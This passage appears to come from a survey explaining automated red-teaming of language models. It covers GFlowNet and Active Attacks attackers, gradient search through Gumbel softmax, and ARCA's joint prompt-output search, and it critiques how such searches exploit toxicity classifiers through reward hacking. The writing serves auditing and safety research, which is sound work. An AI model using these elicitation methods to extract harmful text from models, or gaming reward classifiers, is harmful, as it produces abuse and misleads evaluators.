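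Sampling prompts in proportion to reward strongly favors those that elicit more toxic responses, because Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the toxicity score to the tenth power. A prompt whose responses all score 0.9 is therefore 1,024 times as likely to be sampled as an equally fluent one whose responses all score 0.45.

Averaging the logarithms also favors prompts whose replies score consistently. Suppose replies to question A always score 0.5, while replies to question B score 0.99 three times in ten and 0.01 otherwise. Perez and colleagues' reward would favor B, but under the GFlowNet reward, A is about a hundred billion times as likely as B if the two are equally fluent. A GFlowNet with these settings would hardly ever write B, which matters to an auditor looking for rare but severe replies.

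The ideal result has the same form as the Gopher attacker's idealized optimum, which was also the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Lee and colleagues point out that GFlowNets for text are equivalent to a known kind of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. The practical difference is mostly in the training. The usual methods train on prompts the current attacker has just generated, so once a subject disappears from its output, the attacker gets no more training on it. The GFlowNet loss can be applied to prompts from any source, and Lee and colleagues train on a mixture of new prompts, some sampled at higher or lower temperatures, and old ones from a stored collection.

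In a second stage, they keep the prompts that scored above 0.7 and were reasonably probable as text, go back to the starting model, and train it on those prompts with ordinary next-token prediction. Every kept prompt counts equally in this stage, whereas in the first, a prompt scoring 0.95 was about eleven times as likely as one scoring 0.75. With Llama 2 as the target, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two.

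### GFlowNets on GPT-2

Lee and colleagues sampled 10,000 prompts from each trained attacker. They measured the toxicity rate (the share of prompts whose responses scored above 0.5 with a hate-speech classifier) and the average cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings.

On GPT-2, the GFlowNet reached both a high toxicity rate and high variety even without the second stage. The curiosity method also found prompts that worked, but they were less varied. Plain reinforcement learning converged on a single prompt. An attacker trained only to imitate existing toxic prompts wrote varied prompts that rarely worked. These results are also shown in charts without stated figures.

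The second stage mattered on models with safety training, where the first-stage attacker's toxicity rate dropped sharply. GPT-2 is easier to attack, so an auditor of a base model may not need the second stage.

The target may not have been a plain base model. Lee and colleagues call it GPT-2, but the printed replies answer requests much as an assistant would, which GPT-2 rarely does without further training. Their attacker had also been trained on 3,003 toxic prompts from two existing collections, while the attacker used on GPT-2-XL had no such examples, so some of the variety may come from those collections. Both the curiosity and GFlowNet papers report that their own method won, so an independent test would be more useful than another chart like theirs.

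### A target that changes during the search

All these attackers face a fixed target, so a prompt that works early in the search keeps working. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) instead repairs the target during the search.

1. The attacker trains for 1,000 steps, and the program saves every prompt that succeeds.
2. The target writes refusals to the saved prompts, under an instruction to refuse, and then trains on these refusals. The old prompts now earn almost nothing.
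3. The program resets the attacker to its starting state, empties its stored collection of prompts, and starts again on the repaired target.

The attacker goes through five rounds, with a repair after each of the first four. A new attacker then learns to write the successful prompts from all rounds. The objective is the GFlowNet reward throughout, and only the model that answers the prompts changes. The repairs added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

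To compare Active Attacks with the plain GFlowNet, Yun and colleagues safety-trained a small chat model on prompts from one method and attacked it with prompts from the other, then swapped the roles. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against the model trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts, while the plain GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against the model trained on Active Attacks prompts.

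Yun and colleagues advertise this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio depends on a tiny denominator, and the 31 percent figure varied a great deal between their three runs. Averaged over all four chat models in the study, the figures are about 28 percent and 0.24 percent, a ratio of about 120. The gap of nearly 30 points is more reliable than the ratio, and it means that the plain GFlowNet missed many prompts that work.

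Yun and colleagues' figures suggest that the later prompts also work on the original models. Before any repair, the four models resisted an average of 11 percent of the more varied Active Attacks prompts, compared with 3 percent of the plain GFlowNet prompts.

None of the targets was a base model, and the repair wouldn't carry over directly, since a base model hasn't been trained to refuse. An auditor could instead train GPT-2 on harmless continuations of the successful prompts. But Gehman and colleagues only partly reduced GPT-2's toxicity by training it on non-toxic documents, so prompts that had already succeeded might keep earning reward for longer.

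### Wording, subject and kind of harm

Yun and colleagues also showed that the usual measures of variety can be misleading. The plain GFlowNet's prompts had fairly distant embeddings, but all the examples printed in the paper ask how to find out where somebody lives. The curiosity method's printed examples are all about weaknesses in computer networks.

They therefore sorted the prompts with Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that assigns harmful text to one of eleven categories, such as hate, privacy or violent crime. Their measure, categorical distance, is essentially the share of prompt pairs that fall into different categories. It is 0 if all prompts are in one category and about 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six. Active Attacks found prompts in six of the eleven categories.

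Categorical distance counts harmless prompts as a twelfth category, so an attacker with half its prompts in "privacy" and half harmless scores 0.5, although it has found only one kind of harm. The measure therefore needs to be read together with the toxicity rate.

The invented examples below show how the three kinds of variety can come apart.

| A hundred prompts that … | Wording | Subject | Kind of harm |
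|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase one request for a neighbor's address | varied | same | same |
| fill one hostile sentence with a hundred group names | same | varied | same |
| ask for addresses, medical records and passwords | varied | varied | same |
| ask, in one fixed form, for an insult, a threat or a false cure | same | varied | varied |

Self-BLEU mainly measures variety in wording and embedding distance mainly measures variety in subject, so a search that rewards both can score well on each and still find only one kind of harm. The kind of variety an auditor needs depends on the purpose. Someone testing whether a base model insults many groups needs variety in subject, and a hundred paraphrases would be of little use. Someone building a prompt filter might want the paraphrases.

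A classifier chosen in advance limits all three. If it scores only hate speech, a prompt that makes GPT-2 print a private person's details earns no toxicity reward. The attacker may still find such a prompt while collecting novelty rewards, but it won't be counted as a success. A classifier with eleven categories covers more harms but still misses any outside them. Repairing the target doesn't help either, because the program repairs only what the classifier has flagged. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits their method and add that an output's harm often depends on its social setting.

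Casper and colleagues' procedure is the only one here that lets the auditor define the harm after seeing what the model writes. In the GPT-3 experiment, people labeled 20,000 of the model's statements as true, false or neither. The researchers had added the third label because many of the samples they read fitted neither of the others. But the labels can only cover harms that turn up in the sample. If GPT-2-XL writes a certain kind of harmful sentence once in 100,000, a sample of 80,000 independently drawn sentences has a 45 percent chance of containing none.

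## Searches that fool the classifier

A program that maximizes a classifier's score looks for text that the classifier rates as toxic, including harmless text that the classifier misjudges. When a search raises the score with text that people would not consider toxic, researchers call this classifier exploitation or reward hacking.

### Errors before the search begins

Suppose 0.1 percent of a model's texts are toxic, and a classifier catches 76 percent of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The five classifiers that Casper and colleagues trained for GPT-2-XL had error rates close to these. Out of 100,000 texts, such a classifier flags 76 of the 100 toxic ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of the flagged texts are toxic.

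The share of flagged texts that are toxic depends heavily on how common toxic text is. If 1 percent of all texts are toxic, 43 percent of the flagged ones are. If 10 percent are toxic, the share rises to 89 percent. A search that finds prompts eliciting more toxic text could therefore make the flags more reliable without any change to the classifier. If a prompt raised the proportion of toxic texts to 30 percent and the classifier still wrongly flagged 1 percent of the non-toxic texts, 97 percent of the flagged texts would be toxic.

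But the 1 percent is an average over the text that the model ordinarily writes. Suppose 0.5 percent of that text consists of harmless sentences about one religion, and the classifier flags all of them. This adds only half a percentage point to its error rate, so it could still recognize more than 99 percent of harmless sentences in a test. A search would choose a prompt that makes the model write harmlessly about that religion over one that elicits toxic text half the time, because the classifier would flag every completion from the first and less than 40 percent from the second.

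A reward that rises steeply near the top of the scale adds to the problem. Perez and colleagues used the reward −log(1 − r) on the Gopher chatbot, where r is the classifier's score. Under this reward, a harmless reply that the classifier wrongly scores 0.99 earns 4.6, while a toxic reply that it correctly scores 0.7 earns only 1.2. The search therefore favors the classifier's most confident errors.

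### True, false or neither

The clearest example comes from a search for false statements, not toxic ones. Casper and colleagues attacked text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and compared several classifiers as reward sources.

The control used five classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labeled true or false. On held-back claims, these classifiers correctly identified 78 percent of the true ones and 75 percent of the false ones. They did much worse on statements generated by GPT-3, labeling 61 percent false when human annotators labeled only 22 percent false. By the annotators' standard, at least about 64 percent of the flagged statements were false alarms, even before the search began.

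The search then raised the share of completions that the classifiers rated false to 95 percent. One attacker wrote strings of swearwords and insults, the other wrote about murders and assaults, and GPT-3 continued in the same vein, often incoherently. Casper and colleagues saw no tendency towards false claims in the completions. A string of swearwords makes no claim, so it can't be false, but a classifier with only two labels has to label it true or false. The classifiers' training data, CREAK, contains only claims, so it didn't teach them how to label abuse.

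The main experiment used CommonClaim, a set of 20,000 GPT-3 statements that people had labeled true, false or neither. To collect the statements, the researchers asked GPT-3 for interesting facts and discarded the 15 percent of its answers that least resembled factual claims. Two people then judged each statement by common knowledge, using "neither" for opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. Classifiers trained on these labels supplied the reward for the attack models, which produced prompts about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia. Many of the completions resembled political misinformation.

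| Source of the classifier's labels | GPT-3's ordinary statements rated false | Completions rated false after the search | What the completions were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, two labels | 61% | 95% | abuse and violent crimes |
| CommonClaim, human labels | 30% | 74% | political claims and fragments |
| CommonClaim, ChatGPT labels | 17% | 76% | abuse and strings of programming terms |

Casper and colleagues conclude that the "neither" label and the use of the model's own text made the reward harder to exploit. The text the attackers found is closer to the goal, but the evidence that it was false is weak. No one labeled the final completions, so the 74 percent comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. Many of the printed completions are broken sentences that are hard to call true or false. The "neither" label can't have been much of a barrier, because the classifiers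 correctly labeled only 19 percent of the sentences that belonged under it, which is worse than random guessing among three labels.

It's also unclear why the search favored political statements. Among the training statements labeled false, none mentioned Republicans, and only one each mentioned Democrats, Obama and Russian politics. Casper and colleagues infer that the classifiers had generalized and learned that the model's political statements are often false. It's also possible that the classifiers were unreliable on a subject that was rare in their training data, and that the search found a region where they usually output "false".

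The last row of the table separates the effects of the labels from those of the text. For this row, ChatGPT labeled the same 20,000 statements with the same three labels, agreeing with the human labelers on 54 percent of them. Judged by ChatGPT's labels, the resulting classifiers did better on held-out statements than those trained on human labels, recognizing 63 percent of the "false" statements (against 44) and 58 percent of the "neither" statements (against 19). Yet the search exploited them as badly as the CREAK classifiers. Using the model's own text and a third label is therefore not enough to prevent exploitation, and accuracy on held-out text is a poor guide to how well a classifier will resist exploitation when used as a reward.

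Labeling the model's own text still helps because it removes errors like CREAK's 61 percent. But the labels describe the model's ordinary output, and a successful search moves the model away from that.

### Polite replies with high scores

Exploitation also affects searches for toxic text. Lee and colleagues usually trained their GFlowNet attacker against Llama 2's chat version with a reward from Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for conversations with AI systems. In one test they replaced Llama Guard with a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, a network designed to process text rather than generate it, and then scored the results with Llama Guard.

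Lee and colleagues print four replies in which Llama 2 politely refuses a request, such as one for ways to harm people with an invented name, and repeats what it is refusing to do. The RoBERTa classifier gave these refusals scores between 0.72 and 0.96, probably because they contain the hostile words of the request, while Llama Guard gave them 0.02 or less. Lee and colleagues say that the curiosity method and plain reinforcement learning exploited the RoBERTa classifier on Llama 2 and Gemma. They don't report what share of the attacker's successes Llama Guard rejected, so the four examples don't show how common the problem is.

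All four prompts are readable English, so a preference for natural prompts, which the GFlowNet reward includes, doesn't prevent all exploitation of the classifier, though it probably prevents one kind. Lee and colleagues warn that giving the toxicity score much more weight would probably push the attacker towards unnatural prompts that the classifier scores highly by mistake.

They kept the RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 and for Dolly, an instruction-following model. That's defensible, because GPT-2 rarely refuses anything, and most of the high-scoring replies they print for it are plainly hateful or violent. But the toxicity rates they report for GPT-2 come from the same classifier that supplied the reward, with no independent check. The classifier also misses some toxic text. In one printed reply, GPT-2 agrees that men can't succeed at the United Nations and lists demeaning reasons, yet the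 reply scores 0.00.

Hong and colleagues present similar errors as successes. They ran their curiosity method against the chat version of Llama 2, with a reward from a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements for detecting implicit hate speech. The search found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier labeled toxic. Almost all the replies they print politely explain that the question makes no sense. When asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, the model replies that cats are not capable of friendship. The classifier gives this reply a toxicity score of 0.99, and it gives 0.51 to a reply that denies the existence of college football.

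Hong and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to explain when a question is incoherent, which may have contributed. Its explanations often state that cats, dogs or children are incapable of something. Many prejudiced statements have the same form, claiming that members of some group lack an ability, and a classifier for implicit hate speech may react to that form.

In a small comparison, 16 people tried to get toxic replies from the same model, and none of their 100 test cases scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated search is powerful. More likely, the search was finding the classifier's mistakes, while the people were trying to elicit toxic text.

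### Passing the gradient through the classifier

The attackers described so far learned only from the score, because gradients can't pass back through sampled tokens. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) gets around this by replacing each sampled token with a mixture of tokens.

1. For each of the six prompt positions, the program stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At the start, all tokens are equally likely.
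2. It converts these probabilities into weights that usually favor one token strongly, with some randomness in which token that is.
3. The target model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings at each position and computes probabilities for the first token of its reply. The program converts these into weights in the same way, feeds the mixture back into the model, and continues until the reply has four tokens.
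4. The classifier reads the mixtures and returns the probability that the reply is safe.
5. The program computes the gradient of this probability back through the classifier and the target model, and changes the stored numbers so that the probability falls. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

The conversion in steps 2 and 3 is the Gumbel softmax. With p(v) for the probability of token v, its weight is

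w(v) = exp((log p(v) + g(v)) / τ) / Σᵤ exp((log p(u) + g(u)) / τ).

Here g(v) is random noise, computed as −log(−log s) from a number s drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. The token with the largest log p(v) + g(v) is an exact random sample from p. The formula replaces choosing the largest with a smooth version, so the weights change gradually with p and have a gradient.

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, adding the noise to the log probabilities gives about −0.49, 0.30 and −1.91. The second token has the largest sum, so it gets the most weight in the mixture: 64 percent at temperature τ = 1 and more than 99.9 percent at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the mixture more like real text but the gradients less smooth.

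GBDA, one of the methods that Jones and colleagues compared with ARCA, treats the prompt the same way but needs a fixed output. The new method extends the mixtures to the reply, so it needs no target sentences, but it does need the weights of both the target model and the classifier. After the search, the program builds an ordinary prompt from the most probable token at each position, and the model generates 15 tokens from it by greedy decoding.

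The target was a two-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, rather than a plain base model. The same network, after training on conversations with safety ratings, also served as the classifier. To check whether the searches had exploited this classifier, Wichers and colleagues scored the replies with a larger, eight-billion-parameter LaMDA classifier and with Perspective. For each method, they counted how many distinct prompts out of 200 led to an unsafe reply.

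| Source of the prompts | Training classifier | Larger classifier, reading prompt and reply | Larger classifier, reading only the reply | Perspective, reading only the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 71% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| Gradient search with a penalty for unnatural prompts | 94% | 86% | 62% | 61% |
| Gradient search with the prompt hidden from the classifier | 24% | 42% | 57% | 21% |
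| Reinforcement learning, as for Gopher | 10% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Crowdworkers' toxic prompts | 1% | 3% | 4% | 8% |

In the first row, the apparent success rate falls from 71 to 12 percent when a different classifier judges the reply alone. The training classifier reads the prompt as context, so the search filled the prompts with slurs and group names until the classifier rated the whole exchange unsafe. Some of the replies contained only stray formatting code.

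Exploiting the classifier does not explain all of the successes. With the penalty for unnatural prompts, 61 percent of the prompts succeeded according to Perspective, which was not given the prompts or used in the search. That is five times the rate for reinforcement learning, whose results vary little between classifiers. Gradients through the classifier therefore gave the search more true successes as well as more false ones. The prompts were more toxic than those of any other method except one, so many of the successes were probably toxic continuations of toxic text.

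### Hiding the prompt

For the third row of the table, Wichers and colleagues gave the classifier the word "Hi" in place of the real prompt. The search could then lower the safety score only by changing the reply. The average Perspective toxicity score of the prompts fell from 0.73 to 0.40. This is the only method whose prompts did clearly better on the larger classifier than on the one it was trained against.

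The classifier can still misjudge the reply itself. Two thirds of the replies in this row were in German, although LaMDA had learned mostly from English text. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the classifier, which had seen little German, sometimes rated harmless German text unsafe, and that the search found this weakness. Another of their methods trains a language model to write the prompts, and all of those prompts were in German. When they translated the replies to these prompts into English before scoring them, the method's success rate fell from 24 to 19 percent. To correct for this one error, which they happened to notice, they report translated scores throughout and also tried removing German tokens from the vocabulary.

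At least part of the gap between 57 percent on the larger classifier and 21 percent on Perspective has a different cause. Many replies mention politicians, religion or extremist groups, and the LaMDA classifiers count opinions about political parties as unsafe, which Perspective wasn't built to do. The gap nearly disappeared with nine prompt tokens and six reply tokens, where all three scoring methods gave 84 or 85 percent.

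Hiding the prompt from the classifier makes it miss replies that are harmful only in answer to a particular question. As a compromise, Wichers and colleagues mention showing the classifier the prompt but blocking the gradient that flows directly from the classifier to the prompt, though they didn't test this.

Wichers and colleagues repeated the search on a harder target, a version of LaMDA trained further to prefer safe replies. With the prompt hidden from the classifier, the search succeeded at most 5 percent of the time on any of the three measures, compared with 18 to 20 percent for the plain gradient search. Many of the successes with the prompt hidden are debatable, because the model merely closed brackets that the prompt had opened. The brackets are an anti-Semitic code, but the larger classifier didn't flag them, so Wichers and colleagues added their own rule to count such replies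 as unsafe.

### Dialects and group names

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of bias in the training data of toxicity classifiers. Crowd raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in text labeled toxic. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity.

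Xu and colleagues measured how methods that make GPT-2 less toxic affect its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. One of these methods, PPLM, uses the gradient of a toxicity classifier to push the model's activations away from toxic text while it writes. PPLM raised GPT-2's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English associated with white speakers, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

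Another method, GeDi, combines GPT-2's probabilities with those of a second model trained on labeled comments. Stronger intervention widened the gap between dialects. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-associated English, and at GeDi's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

A search for toxic prompts uses the same kind of classifier but tries to raise its score. If lowering the score drives GPT-2 away from a dialect and from the names of minorities, raising it should drive the model towards them, whether or not the text is hostile. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues didn't run such a search. It fits the GPT-2-XL attackers, which settled on subjects such as homosexuality, though they also elicited openly hostile sentences.

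For an auditor, this error does more damage than a preference for programming terms, because the results look plausible. If an audit reports that a model writes toxic text about gay people, the cause could be the model, the classifier or both. A developer who trained the model to avoid every flagged completion would also train it to avoid harmless sentences about gay people. Borkan and colleagues' method gives the auditor a simple way to check, which is to replace the group name in a flagged completion and score it again, or to compare the completion's score with that of a harmless sentence that uses the same name.

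### A second classifier

Hong and colleagues checked whether their attackers had merely fooled the RoBERTa hate-speech classifier. They scored the replies from their Dolly experiment with two other toxicity classifiers, whose scores had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with RoBERTa's. They concluded that the attackers had not overfitted to one classifier.

The high correlation between the classifiers doesn't support this conclusion. The replies range from plainly harmless to plainly abusive, and any two reasonable classifiers will agree about the extremes, which is enough to produce one. The classifier with the 0.92 correlation came from the ToxiGen project, as did the one that scored the reply about cats 0.99.

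Agreement between two classifiers is also weak evidence when they were trained on similar data. If the same kinds of raters labeled the same kinds of comments, both classifiers will probably misjudge the same dialects and group names. In the example from the start of this section, suppose a second classifier also catches 76 percent of toxic texts, independently of the first, and the auditor keeps only texts that both flag. About 58 of the 100 toxic texts remain. The number of harmless texts that remain depends on how often the second classifier also flags the ones the first flagged by mistake.

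| Share of the first classifier's false alarms that the second repeats | Harmless texts that both flag | Toxic share of the texts that both flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated errors) | 10 | 85% |
| 10% | 100 | 37% |
| 50% | 500 | 10% |

The second classifier raises the toxic share from 7 to 85 percent if its errors are unrelated to the first classifier's, but barely changes the share if it repeats half of those errors.

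The RoBERTa classifier and Llama Guard probably disagreed so sharply about Llama 2's refusals because the first was trained to detect hate speech in a piece of text and the second to judge conversations with an AI system. LaMDA's larger classifier is a weaker check because it belongs to the same model family as the classifier used in the search, but it still rejected most of the plain gradient search's successes. A second classifier is most useful when its training data and definition of harm differ from the first's, and the auditor can then use their disagreements to choose which texts to read.

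As a further check, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify 3,000 replies from each method, and it agreed with RoBERTa on about 76 percent of them. If each classifier had flagged replies at random at its own rate, they would have agreed on about 53 percent. In the published table, RoBERTa labeled 44.5 percent of the replies toxic, but both classifiers labeled only 23.6 percent toxic, so almost half of RoBERTa's flags were false alarms by GPT-4's judgment.

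That figure may rest on a labeling mistake. Hong and colleagues report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, but their table yields these numbers only for the harmless replies, and only if the RoBERTa and GPT-4 axes are swapped. With the axes swapped, GPT-4 confirmed 87 percent of RoBERTa's flags, but RoBERTa missed nearly half of what GPT-4 called toxic. This reading is more plausible because the instructions told GPT-4 to count as toxic anything that might make anyone uncomfortable, a far wider category than hate speech. Either way, the reported F1 score of 0.81 is for harmless replies, and the score for toxic replies is 0.66.

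### Reading the results

The remaining check is for people to read a small sample of the completions the search found. If readers call 60 of 100 randomly chosen flagged completions toxic, the true share is probably between 50 and 70 percent. A sample of this size would have shown whether the political completions from GPT-3 were false, and Casper and colleagues already had annotators under contract. Wichers and colleagues rated the coherence and toxicity of 50 prompts from each method by hand, but they did not rate the replies.

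The sample has to be random, since a few hand-picked examples can make any search look good or bad. Readers also disagree with each other. The two annotators gave the same label to only 60.5 percent of the CommonClaim statements, and for 11.7 percent one said "true" and the other "false". The choice of readers matters too, because readers who don't know a dialect will repeat the error that the classifier learned from people like them.

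People can't read fast enough to supply the reward for 100,000 prompts, so human review usually comes after the search and can only reveal that the search went wrong. An auditor could add the misjudged texts to the classifier's training data and search again, but the next search might find other errors, and none of these four experiments included this step. Jones and colleagues replaced neural classifiers with a score based on single words because their optimizer kept finding texts that the classifiers misjudged.

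## Searching for the prompt and the output together

All the searches described so far change only the prompt. The toxic text either comes from a list written beforehand, or the model generates it and a classifier then scores it. In another set of experiments, Jones and colleagues searched over the prompt and the output together. They looked for harmless prompts that lead GPT-2 and GPT-J to toxic outputs, without choosing those outputs in advance.

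### The constrained problem and its relaxation

Let f(x) be the greedy completion of the prompt x. A function φ, which Jones and colleagues call the auditing objective, scores how well a prompt and an output match the behavior they are looking for. The problem is then

maximize over x and o: φ(x, o), subject to f(x) = o.

Almost any score can serve as φ. In the reversal experiments, φ was 1 if the output was the chosen comment and 0 otherwise. In the search for toxic statements about celebrities, φ was the sum of scores that rewarded starting the prompt with the celebrity's name, keeping the prompt non-toxic and producing a toxic output. Searching for a different behavior requires a new φ but no training, whereas the Gopher attacker would have to be retrained.

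The constraint is the hard part. Each prompt has exactly one greedy completion of a given length, so for three-token outputs, only one pair in 127 trillion satisfies it. Changing one token of a valid pair usually breaks it, and a search that moved only between valid pairs could hardly move at all. The constraint also has no gradient, because greedy decoding picks a discrete token at every step. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a second term in the objective:

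maximize over x and o: φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The log-likelihood is never above zero, so the second term penalizes pairs that the model is unlikely to produce. If the probability is at least 0.5, the original constraint holds (barring a tie at exactly 0.5), because each token's probability is at least as large as the product of them all.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between a high φ and a high probability. Suppose pair A has φ = −0.1 and a probability of 0.001, while pair B has φ = −3 and a probability of 0.3. With λ = 1, A scores −7.0 and B scores −4.2, so B ranks higher. With λ = 0.1, A scores −0.8 and B scores −3.1, so A ranks higher, even though greedy decoding may never produce it. If λ is too large, the search finds likely but harmless pairs.

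A badly chosen weight wastes time but can't produce a false success. After every swap, the program runs the model and checks the original conditions. It reports a solution only when φ is above a threshold and f(x) = o, meaning that o is the model's greedy completion of x. If it finds no solution after 50 passes through the prompt and the output, it stops.

### Why the output is a variable

Since the prompt determines the greedy completion, the program could change only the prompt to maximize φ(x, f(x)). Jones and colleagues argue that this gives the search too little guidance when the behavior is rare.

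Suppose GPT-2 continues the current prompt with a compliment. A search over prompts alone might try thousands of token swaps and get only harmless phrases with nearly the same score. The joint search can replace the compliment with an insult right away, then look for prompt tokens that make the insult more likely. Each better prompt raises the insult's log-likelihood, even while the greedy completion is still a compliment.

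A fixed target sentence guides the search in the same way, but a joint search can also change the target. If an insult is hard to elicit, the program can replace one of its words with one that fits the prompt better, so researchers don't have to guess which insult the model is most likely to write.

### What the ordinary gradient leaves out

The optimizer is again ARCA, which changes one token at a time. For a token in the prompt, it ranks the vocabulary with averaged gradients, as in the reversal experiments. For a token in the output, gradients alone aren't enough. The log-likelihood of a three-token output shows why:

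log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁) + log p(o₃ | x, o₁, o₂).

Suppose the program is replacing o₂. The first term doesn't involve o₂. In the third term, o₂ is part of the model's input, so the term has a gradient with respect to o₂'s embedding. In the middle term, o₂ is the token the model predicts. The model takes x and o₁ as input and returns 50,257 probabilities, and o₂ only determines which one to look up. Its embedding isn't used in that calculation, so the gradient of the middle term is zero.

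The ordinary gradient therefore shows which choices of o₂ would make o₃ more likely, but not whether the model would generate o₂. The gradient of the whole log-likelihood with respect to o₃, the last token, is zero because no later token depends on it.

The exact check can't make up for this. When the program chooses the last token and the log-likelihood has no gradient, φ alone ranks the vocabulary. The 32 candidates are then the most toxic tokens, whether or not they fit the sentence. The check finds the best of these, but a milder insult that fits perfectly might rank 200th and never be tested.

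ARCA fixes the problem by splitting the objective. If v is the candidate for position i, its score is, up to a constant that is the same for every candidate,

φ(x, o with v at position i) + λ log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v) + λ log p(v | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁).

The gradient misses the last term, which Jones and colleagues call the autoregressive term. This term can be computed exactly, because a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position. Only the other terms need a linear estimate. Swapping one output token works as follows.

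1. The model reads the prompt and the output up to position i, which gives the exact autoregressive term for all 50,257 tokens.
2. The program averages the gradients of the remaining terms at 32 random tokens, as in the reversal experiments. The dot product of this average with a token's embedding estimates how that token would affect the rest of the objective.
3. The program adds the exact and the estimated parts and keeps the 32 tokens with the highest totals.
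4. It computes the true objective for these 32 and puts the best one into the output.

Suppose the program is choosing the last token with λ = 1. Candidate A has a toxicity of 0.9 but a probability of one in a million after the preceding text, and candidate B has a toxicity of 0.6 and a probability of 0.02. A scores higher on the logarithm of toxicity alone (−0.1 against −0.5), but B scores higher once the autoregressive term is added (−4.4 against −13.9).

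Each swap takes about 65 runs of the model. With three prompt tokens and three output tokens, 50 passes make 300 swaps, which take at most about 19,500 runs. Testing every token in the vocabulary at a single position would take 50,257 runs. The program can't change the length of the prompt or the output during a search, and Jones and colleagues leave adjustable lengths to future work.

### Toxicity one token at a time

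To search for toxic outputs, φ has to measure toxicity. Instead of a neural classifier, which their optimizer had fooled, Jones and colleagues used a score that treats each token separately:

φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − t(xᵢ)) + Σ log t(oᵢ).

The first sum runs over the prompt and the second over the output. Here t(v) is the probability that the token v is toxic when read alone, according to Detoxify, an open-source neural classifier. The program computes these values once and stores them in a fixed table of 50,257 entries, so the search doesn't need to run the classifier. A classifier that reads whole texts can make errors on any of the trillions of odd token combinations that a search might try. With the table, every error belongs to a single token, and a person could check the highest entries before the search starts. The table also saves time, because the program can look up φ exactly for every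 candidate instead of estimating it.

The disadvantage is that the score ignores how words combine. The table below gives invented toxicity values for four outputs of three tokens each.

| Output | Toxicity of each token | Sum of logarithms | Is any token above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| three swearwords in a row | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | yes |
| "small black hole" | 0.02, 0.6, 0.3 | −5.6 | yes |
| "you are stupid" | 0.01, 0.01, 0.95 | −9.3 | yes |
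| "go back home" | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −13.8 | no |

"Go back home" is the most hostile of the four phrases when said to an immigrant, but it gets the lowest score because each word is harmless. The astronomical phrase scores higher than a direct insult. Each of the two harmless words in "you are stupid" lowers its score by 4.6 points, so the sum favors outputs in which every token is offensive. A search with this objective will tend to find strings of crude words rather than sentences that express contempt. It can also miss an insult that the tokenizer splits into pieces, if no piece looks offensive by itself.

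Prompt scoring has the same problem, because a prompt made of individually harmless tokens gets almost the full score for harmlessness, even if the tokens together insinuate something harmful.

### Surprise toxicity

Jones and colleagues searched for what they call surprise toxicity. A prompt and output qualified if the model produced the output under greedy decoding, every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01 and at least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5. Prompts were two to six tokens long, and outputs were within one token of the prompt's length. The published chart averages over 200 random restarts.

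ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models at all lengths, while AutoPrompt, which ranks tokens by a single gradient, never found one. Jones and colleagues credit ARCA's autoregressive term, and the earlier experiments support this. The two optimizers also differ in gradient averaging, but that was the only difference that mattered in the reversal experiments, and AutoPrompt often succeeded there. Averaging therefore probably doesn't explain why AutoPrompt never succeeded here.

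AutoPrompt's failure also shows that a failed search can be weak evidence that no such prompt-output pairs exist. An auditor who had only AutoPrompt would have seen it fail at fifteen combinations of lengths on each of two models. Repeating the search would have made the absence of such pairs look more certain, although ARCA shows that they exist. Repeating a search makes bad luck a less likely explanation for its failure, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the optimizer.

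The test has no comparison with random harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are or how much better the search is than guessing. ARCA's success rate is the share of searches that end with a pair. It is some evidence of how well the optimizer works, but very little evidence of how often GPT-2 would insult an ordinary user. As in the reversal experiments, the outputs are also so short that the full text might be harmless.

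### Accusations against celebrities

The plain objective often gave unnatural prompt-output pairs, so Jones and colleagues again rewarded likely prompts and fixed the prompt's opening words, this time to a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a". They used six names, including two U.S. presidents and a tennis player. The program searched for the rest of the prompt and the whole output.

They report hundreds of prompts that make GPT-2 write toxic statements about celebrities. Most of the printed outputs accuse the celebrity of a sexual offense, describe them in crude sexual terms, or call them a killer or a racist. No one had listed these outputs in advance, which a search with fixed targets would have required.

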